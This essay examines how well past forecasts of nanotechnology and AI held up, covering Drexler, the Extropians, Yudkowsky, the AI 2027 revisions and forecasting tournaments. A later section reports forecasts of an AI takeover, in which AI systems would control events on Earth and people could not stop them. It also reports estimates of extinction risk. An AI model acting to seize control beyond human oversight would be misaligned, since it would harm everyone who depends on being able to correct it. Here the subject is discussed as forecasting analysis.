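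Forecasters can sometimes reasonably keep predicting that a technology is the same number of years away. Suppose it needs one unpredictable insight, and each year there is a 3% chance that somebody has it. There is then about a 50% chance that the insight will come within 23 years, and this stays true every year until it comes. AI Impacts points out more generally that some reasonable estimates stay the same as time passes.

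Armstrong and Sotala distinguish insights from "grind", progress that comes from plenty of work and money and is easier to schedule. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Drexler could not defend his forecasts by saying that insights are unpredictable, because he maintained that nanotechnology needed only engineering.

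### From possible to soon

Drexler understood the difference between what physics allows and what people will do. In a passage in Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler describes his work as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" rather than the time-dependent results of human actions. His model was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed on paper how rockets could reach space. Tsiolkovsky published his main results in 1903, 54 years before the first satellite flew.

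A forecaster who wants to put a date on a sound design has to estimate when somebody will pay for the work, how much they will pay, how long the work will take and whether the funding will last. Drexler's fifteen-year answer to Gore covered only the length of the work, and it assumed generous funding. The date implied by "fifteen years from the start of a serious programme" gets a year later every year until the programme starts. Much of the slippage in nanotechnology dates may therefore have happened because nobody had begun the project, rather than because forecasters misjudged how long it would take.

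In 1997, Yudkowsky wrote that nanotechnology "might well be a single breakthrough away" and that breakthroughs can occur at any time. He expected several years to pass before "Big Money" went into developing the singularity, and gave odds of two to one (about 67%) that either the singularity or the end of the world would follow within two years of that investment. Companies have been spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI since 2023 at the latest. If that counts as the money he meant, his forecast failed, with a penalty of 0.44 under the squared scoring rule.

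Some forecasters based their dates on when they thought the world would need a technology. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky described this as the probable deadline for getting there before more destructive technologies did, not as the most likely date. Merkle's date of 2010 to 2020 for molecular manufacturing was similarly based on when chipmakers would need it to keep up their pace. Both men explained where their dates came from, but people who repeat a date tend to leave out the explanation.

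This error is harder to test than the others because nobody has listed all the technologies that physics allowed at a given time and counted how many came quickly. Some did, including the atomic bomb. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States exploded a bomb in July 1945. A forecaster whose confidence was based on physics would have been right in that case, but only because a government at war was willing to spend almost any amount.

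### How one delay spreads

Forecasters expected assemblers to build better computers, better computers to produce AI, and AI to speed up everything else, so a delay in one technology would make delays in the later ones more likely. As an invented example, suppose the assembler has a 50% chance of arriving on time, and each later technology has a 60% chance if the one before it is on time and a 10% chance if it is late. Better computers then have a 35% chance of arriving on time, and AI has a 27.5% chance.

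| Technology | Chance of arriving on time |
|---|---|
| Assembler | 50% |
| Computer built by assemblers | 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% |
| AI that needs such a computer | 0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 10% = 27.5% |

A forecaster who takes the first two steps for granted will give the AI a 60% chance, more than twice the right figure. Because the technologies affect one another, the chance that all three are late is also higher, at about 41%. It would be 24% if each had the same overall chance but they were independent.

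Drexler's 1995 list seems to show the risk of making several forecasts depend on one technology, since revival from cryonic storage and uploading both required the assembler. This is only one example, and other causes could also have delayed those technologies.

Members of the Extropians' list casually made chained forecasts. Michael Lorrey expected human-level AI to go from the laboratory to the market within a decade, because the laboratory AI would speed up the improvement of computers. Yudkowsky and another member, Dan Clemmensen, believed the singularity could come at any time, and Yudkowsky jokingly hailed Zyvex, a new nanotechnology company, as a possible trigger. Clemmensen had predicted in May 1996 that the singularity would happen within ten years.

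Yudkowsky also argued that the singularity would come by 2025 because, measured in years of progress at the 1974 rate, 2025 was "well into the 22nd century". That would require progress between 1974 and 2025 to average about two and a half times its 1974 speed. He was using faster progress as a reason to expect the singularity, which was itself supposed to cause the faster progress.

Basing one forecast on another reduces its reliability less if the later technology can be developed without the earlier one. In the example, AI has only a 10% chance of arriving on time if the computer it needs is late. AI was in fact developed without assemblers.

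### Borrowed dates

Clemmensen told Yudkowsky that they had reached their conclusions independently and that he had been "very reassured" to find Yudkowsky's work. Agreement is reassuring when people have used different evidence, but these two were posting to the same list, and Yudkowsky's misremembered date shows how easily a wrong number could pass from one forecast into another.

Muehlhauser found that three groups made about 70% of the forecasts in the cleaned-up collection (46 of 65). The earliest AI scientists made five, the futurists of the 1990s made 18, and people interviewed by the transhumanist Alexander Kruel made 23.

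Muehlhauser's point is about how the sample was collected, and it doesn't mean that 70% of the forecasters copied one another. Kruel's interviewees included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the early AI researcher Nils Nilsson and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who were hardly a close group. But the people who assembled the sample worked for the institute that had created LessWrong, where most of Kruel's interviews appeared, so they found the forecasts nearest to them. Contractors who knew the machine-learning community might have found quite different ones. The patterns in the collection, including the preference for about twenty years, may therefore reflect these groups more than forecasters in general.

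The 18 futurists are the forecasters most likely to have copied from others, since they shared mailing lists or corresponded with people on them, and several borrowed Moravec's figures. By a standard formula, *n* forecasts whose errors have an average correlation *r* provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. Nobody has measured *r* for this group, but if it were 0.5, the 18 forecasts would be equivalent to about two independent ones.

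Forecasters who copy each other can spread a good method as easily as a bad one. The Extropians' AI dates, for example, now look fairly plausible partly because so many Extropians followed Moravec.

### Why AI escaped the worst of this

Early AI forecasts also slipped. I. J. Good's predicted date moved two years later for every year that passed, and the other early forecasts did no better. But from about 2012 AI began to get closer, while the molecular assembler stayed about as far away as ever.

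The first reason is that AI forecasters could extend a measured trend, the price of computing. A trend helps only if it measures what is holding the technology back, and computing power turned out to be much closer to what AI lacked than the size of parts was to what nanotechnology lacked. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) told a congressional committee that electronic and mechanical devices were shrinking in length by a factor of 5.6 per decade, so most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. At that rate, a part one millimetre across in 2003 would not shrink to 100 nanometres until about 2056. More importantly, the size of existing parts did not show how well anyone could place molecules.

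Measurement also lets forecasters find their mistakes quickly. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala expected AI experts to forecast badly because the experts got almost no feedback. Experts now get it, at least on short-term forecasts. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict the longest time horizon that AI would reach, at an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress that the median expert had forecast for the next eight months appeared in less than three weeks.

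The second reason is that customers paid for each step. In a list debate about failed forecasts of space travel, Finney pointed out that extrapolating the human speed record from about 1970 would have put people at Jupiter by 2000. Lorrey answered that space technology had depended on public policy and military strategy, and that private companies could not legally compete until the late 1980s. Speeds could therefore stop rising whenever governments lost interest, as they did after the Moon landings.

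Armstrong and colleagues propose testing trends of this kind by asking whether they would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law does well because so many companies had a reason to keep improving chips that it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped them all. It seems to need little more than a working market and no great catastrophe. Drexler's fifteen-year schedule does badly because it depended on a funding decision that was never made.

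Office workers and video game players paid for better chips, which AI researchers used long before they had much to sell. Nobody was buying molecular tools in such quantities for other purposes.

The AI boom of the 1980s showed that sales alone were not enough. It was built on expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. One at the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, then shrank. People had to write the rules for each new system largely by hand, so a faster computer did not make it much more capable. Neural networks do improve with more computing power, which gave companies a reason to spend their AI revenue on larger models.

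## What does this record say about trusting current AI forecasts?

AI dates from forecasters whose 1990s dates failed deserve modestly less weight. Those failures are weak evidence about the much larger number of forecasters who came to AI later. Several groups of careful forecasters have underestimated AI progress since 2022, so preferring later dates is not a safe correction.

### Who still has a link to the Extropians?

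Yudkowsky is the most direct link, since his essays on LessWrong drew many people into work on the dangers of AI. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, where Sandberg and Armstrong worked and Hanson was an affiliate. Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, brought the same concerns to a wider public. Hanson's idea futures were a forerunner of the markets where people now bet on when AI milestones will be reached.

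Jason Matheny, who had also worked at Bostrom's institute, later ran a forecasting programme for the American intelligence agencies. Its tournaments helped the psychologist Philip Tetlock identify superforecasters, people whose forecasts are consistently much more accurate than average. Tetlock later helped found the Forecasting Research Institute, but he had been scoring experts' forecasts since the 1980s, independently of the Extropians.

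The veterans no longer agree about AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes an online debate that January between More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, who had all been active on the Extropians' list. Vita-More told the others, "We're not aligned." Yudkowsky, once an enthusiast for superintelligence, now argues that if anyone builds it, everyone will die. More replied that people are already dying of old age and that AI could help.

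Most people who forecast AI today started much later than the 1990s transhumanists. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Of the respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of that group had five years or less. Nobody seems to have counted how many current forecasters have a personal link to the Extropians, but they must be a small minority.

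Indirect influence is wider, since many newcomers have read Yudkowsky or Bostrom. The survey's organisers recruited mainly through a newsletter and posts on X, and half the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. People who already expect AI soon are more likely to join such a survey, as they were to join the Extropians.

### The case for discounting

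By 2022 Yudkowsky was publicly treating human extinction from AI as virtually certain. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that readers should give this estimate no more weight than those of other able people who had thought about the subject for a long time. (He is not the Garfinkel who criticised Drexler in 1990.) He gave several examples of what he considered dramatic and overconfident predictions:

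- **Nanotechnology.** In an essay last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected somebody to misuse it and destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first.
- **His own AI project.** In 2001 the Singularity Institute's best guess was that its AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also began work on a new programming language, Flare, to help build it.
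- **How AI would develop.** In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team with modest computers finding a few deep insights and writing an AI that could improve its own code. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge, and AI has since needed enormous amounts of both.

Garfinkel thought the nanotechnology forecast was informative because it closely resembled the current one. In both cases, Yudkowsky had studied an emerging technology closely and concluded, with far more confidence than most people, that it would soon kill everyone. But Garfinkel acknowledged that he had selected bad predictions and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. His examples show that Yudkowsky has made serious mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate how often he makes them.

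Drexler has drawn a similar objection. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, recommended his recent writing on AI, and another user pointed out that he had come last in Tabarrok's grading. The second user was less concerned about the dates than about Drexler's influence, because his highly persuasive arguments about the future had turned out badly wrong and his standing in these circles did not seem to have suffered.

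### The replies

Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast. His website asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. One defender compared quoting the 1999 essay to digging up somebody's school essays. Garfinkel's supporters answered that disavowing a forecast does not remove it from the record, and that what matters is whether the forecaster learned from it.

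There is some evidence that Yudkowsky learned from his early mistakes. In a 2021 essay he made fun of his own 1999 forecasts, which put self-improving AI in 2020 and a nanotechnology war before 2015, and noted that he had attached no probabilities to them. He has also become reluctant to name years, which prevents him from repeating the mistake but makes his current views harder to check. His youth does not excuse his position in the 2008 debate, when he was 29, though his defenders mostly say that he was right.

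Other readers thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. One argued that people who raise important new questions will have mixed records, and that people can avoid being wrong by never saying anything bold. That reader recommended correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still taking his ideas very seriously. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but he was writing for people who already took AI risk seriously and mainly needed to know whether the chance of disaster was closer to 5% or 99%.

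The exact figure can matter a lot. Suppose a charity wants to prevent a pandemic that would wipe out humanity. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, the charity's success will save humanity in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it will save humanity in half. A donor who adopts the higher figure will value the charity's work 5,000 times less than one who adopts the lower figure.

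Drexler's defender said that if everything on Drexler's 1995 list happened in the next thirty years, he would have been "off by a factor of two", and thought this should count mostly as a win. Doubling Drexler's 31 years would give him until 2057, whereas Mullins's already generous 30% rule gives him until about 2035. More importantly, the defender assumes that the events will happen, while the objector was confident that no more than one of them would.

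A better defence is that readers can judge an argument without trusting its author, provided they can check it themselves. Drexler has almost stopped giving dates, and people who recommend him say he is worth reading for what might be possible. His dates for the assembler were wrong, but he was right that a machine could place carbon without the "magic fingers" Smalley said it would need. Few readers can check a claim about the chemistry of diamond surfaces or the motives of a future AI, so for such claims they have to rely partly on the author's record.

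### How much should one failed date count?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a rough answer. Suppose a forecaster has given one date for nanotechnology and another for AI. In this invented example, there is a 50% chance that the forecaster is sound, in which case each date has a 60% chance of being right. Otherwise the forecaster is too optimistic, and each date has a 20% chance. The AI date therefore starts with a 40% chance of being right.

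Now the nanotechnology date fails. If optimism affects everything this person forecasts, a miss is twice as likely from an optimist (80%) as from a sound forecaster (40%). The chance that the forecaster is sound falls from one half to one third, and the AI date's chance falls to 33%:

1/3 × 60% + 2/3 × 20% = 33%

If the forecaster went wrong because of something specific to nanotechnology, such as misunderstanding surface chemistry, the failed forecast is no evidence about AI and the chance stays at 40%.

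| What the reader knows | Chance of being sound about AI | Chance that the AI date holds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| One miss, caused by general optimism | 33% | 33% |
| One miss, caused by something specific to the field | 50% | 40% |
| One miss, with either cause equally likely | 42% | 37% |
| Four independent misses, caused by general optimism | 6% | 22% |

Several independent misses therefore make a large difference, while a single miss makes little. Drexler's four misses in "Future Forecasts" are connected, so they should count as little more than one. Yudkowsky predicted both nanotechnology and AI too early, which looks more like general optimism.

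Direct evidence about AI can easily outweigh the discount. Suppose new results are three times as likely if the forecast date for AI is right as if it is wrong. They would raise a 33% chance that the date is right to 60%, and a 40% chance to 67%. The new results add 27 points in either case, while the cause of the old failure changes the estimate by only seven.

### Do forecasters now use better methods?

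Moravec could measure the price of computing but had to guess how it related to intelligence. Forecasters can now measure what AI does, for example with METR's time horizons. They usually give probabilities, and many make forecasts for the next year, which can soon be checked. The 2025 survey tested such forecasts.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
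|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
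| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts of test scores were good, especially given that several of the scores more than doubled in a year. The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory, underestimating revenue by almost half and overestimating public concern about threefold. One participant graded their own forecasts in the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Those forecasts were somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on revenue. The 1990s forecasters rarely did this, except for Kurzweil, who graded himself very generously.

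But accuracy over one year has not shown who is right about the long run. Participants who expected machines to do every task by 2030 were about as accurate over that year as those who expected it later. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores mean for ordinary work.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all programming at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the project, introduced the scenario by saying the team was "highly uncertain".

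He already had a good record. In 2021 he forecast the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting nearly all of it right. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also helped write *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge. Two of the mistakes Alexander lists were dates that were too late. The forecast had the United States restricting chip exports to China in 2024 and AI beating people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022.

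The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) mainly argues that the team did not justify the shape of its growth curves and left out important variables. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. Yudkowsky's 1996 series reached infinity in a finite time for the same reason, and both calculations are only as reliable as their assumptions about how fast the doublings shorten.

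The AI Futures Project took titotal's criticism well. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the article for errors before it was published. The team admitted that a graph it had circulated did not show a typical run of the model, and it dropped one of its arguments for accelerating growth. In July 2025, Lifland pushed his own predicted date two years further into the future, partly because of corrections to the model.

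AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records the two men's median dates for AI that at least matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both dates about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
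|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Not recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The forecast's single most likely year had been 2027, which can come well before the median if there is a long tail of later possibilities. Several newspapers nevertheless reported the later dates as a retreat from 2027. Kokotajlo's date did move about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, a slope of about 3 by the earlier measure of receding dates. But over the whole period from 2021 to April 2026, its slope was close to zero, and Lifland's date moved nearly six years earlier for every year that passed.

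Lifland's forecast shows that discounting early dates can be risky. He chose 2060 partly because he assumed that people interested in AI and AI safety were biased towards early dates. That assumption was sensible, and the 1990s record supports it, but within four years he had changed his date to 2031.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the team's own scenario. The best score on a test of fixing software faults was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. By August the team had raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%.

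In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the August revision, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put most weight on "coding uplift", the number of times faster programmers work with AI than without it. They use it to estimate when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. In the simplest version of their method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

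| Assumptions | Date when AI can replace the programmers |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's figures | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of ten months | Early 2030 |
| Current uplift of only 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

As in Moravec's calculation, the date depends much more on the doubling time than on the required level. The new method has the advantage of using uplift, which is much closer than computing power to what the forecasters want to predict. But the measurements are poor. Anthropic's employees estimated an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low.

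Two other methods, which use time horizons and company revenue, gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. He found this somewhat reassuring, but he had chosen the assumptions for all three, so they are not independent. The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, a condition similar to the one in Drexler's answer to Gore. If governments slow AI down, nobody will be able to show that these forecasts were wrong.

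### When cautious forecasters were too slow

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups had badly underestimated AI.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
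| Its score on a broad test of knowledge (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on understanding long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Under the squared scoring rule, the penalty for the Olympiad question was about 0.95 for the superforecasters and about 0.84 for the experts. Answering 50% would have given a penalty of 0.25.

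The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as machines actually removed, and they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be cheaper than it was. They erred in opposite directions in different fields, as Drexler and Moravec did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, but individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple formula that extended current trends.

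The institute now also runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported that nearly all of the panel's forecasts were much more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast whether and when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this would happen, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

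These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance conditional on it happening this century reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The experts' conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall median falls in about 2057. Kokotajlo's median for a harder milestone is almost thirty years earlier.

The panel's short-term forecasts suggest that it also underestimates the pace of AI progress. AI had nearly reached the level the panel forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey closed. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2030, but a projection from test scores put the best models well past eight hours by September 2026. The broader milestone could still take much longer, because AI remains unreliable at much ordinary work. But the panel's software forecast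 was several years too late, so its 2050 estimate isn't a safely cautious one.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. Christiano was a child when the Extropians published their dates. He helped to invent the main method of training AI on human feedback, and *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026.

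*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Paul Christiano's estimate. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires such a system and both figures apply to the same year, they imply about a 30% chance of a takeover once the system exists.

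The 1990s record bears on only part of this forecast. The chance of a catastrophe by a given year is the chance that sufficiently powerful AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that such an AI would cause one. Someone who has often been too early deserves less trust on the first number. The second depends on how the AI would behave and how well people could control it, and missed dates are hardly evidence about that. Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast had the same two parts. He was wrong that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, but nobody has been able to test whether it would have destroyed humanity.

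The 2022 tournament also suggests that timing explains only part of the disagreement about risk. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave it 3%, according to a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. A follow-up survey asked some participants to suppose that human-level AI had arrived by 2070.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
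|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI, with no assumption about when AI arrives | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction, if human-level AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

Both groups became more worried, but the experts' figure was still six times as high. The expert sample was small and the wording of the two questions differed slightly, so the ratios are rough. But most of the gap remained when everyone assumed the same deadline for AI.

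Forecasters can't build a normal track record on catastrophes such as human extinction. Any old forecast of extinction that someone can check must have been wrong, because nobody would be left to check a correct one. Each year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence against high estimates of the risk. Suppose a reader thinks the yearly risk of an AI takeover is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. After one year without a takeover, the probability that the risk is 10% falls only from 50% to 47%.

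In the tournament, people who forecast well over a few years disagreed about the distant risks, so their accuracy is little help in choosing among long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk. For the long-range questions, it also tried rewarding participants who best predicted what the others would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower risk estimates, but that skill may have little bearing on how well they judge the risk of AI killing people.

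### Two veterans who changed their minds

Giulio Prisco met Max More through the Extropians' list in the late 1990s. He liked its optimism but thought its predicted dates were unrealistic. Recent progress in AI has changed his mind, and in *A conversation with Max More* he says he is now far more optimistic about all the technologies the Extropians cared about. More has become warier about the near future. He doubts that current language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing soon, and he expects regulation and culture to slow the adoption of new technology.

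Prisco is counting on AI to bring about the other technologies, as Drexler counted on the assembler. Prisco has better grounds, because AI already does useful research, while the assembler never existed. But a treatment for ageing still has to go through years of human trials, however quickly an AI designs it. Max More recommends cryonics as an emergency plan because the biological breakthroughs may not arrive in time for his generation.
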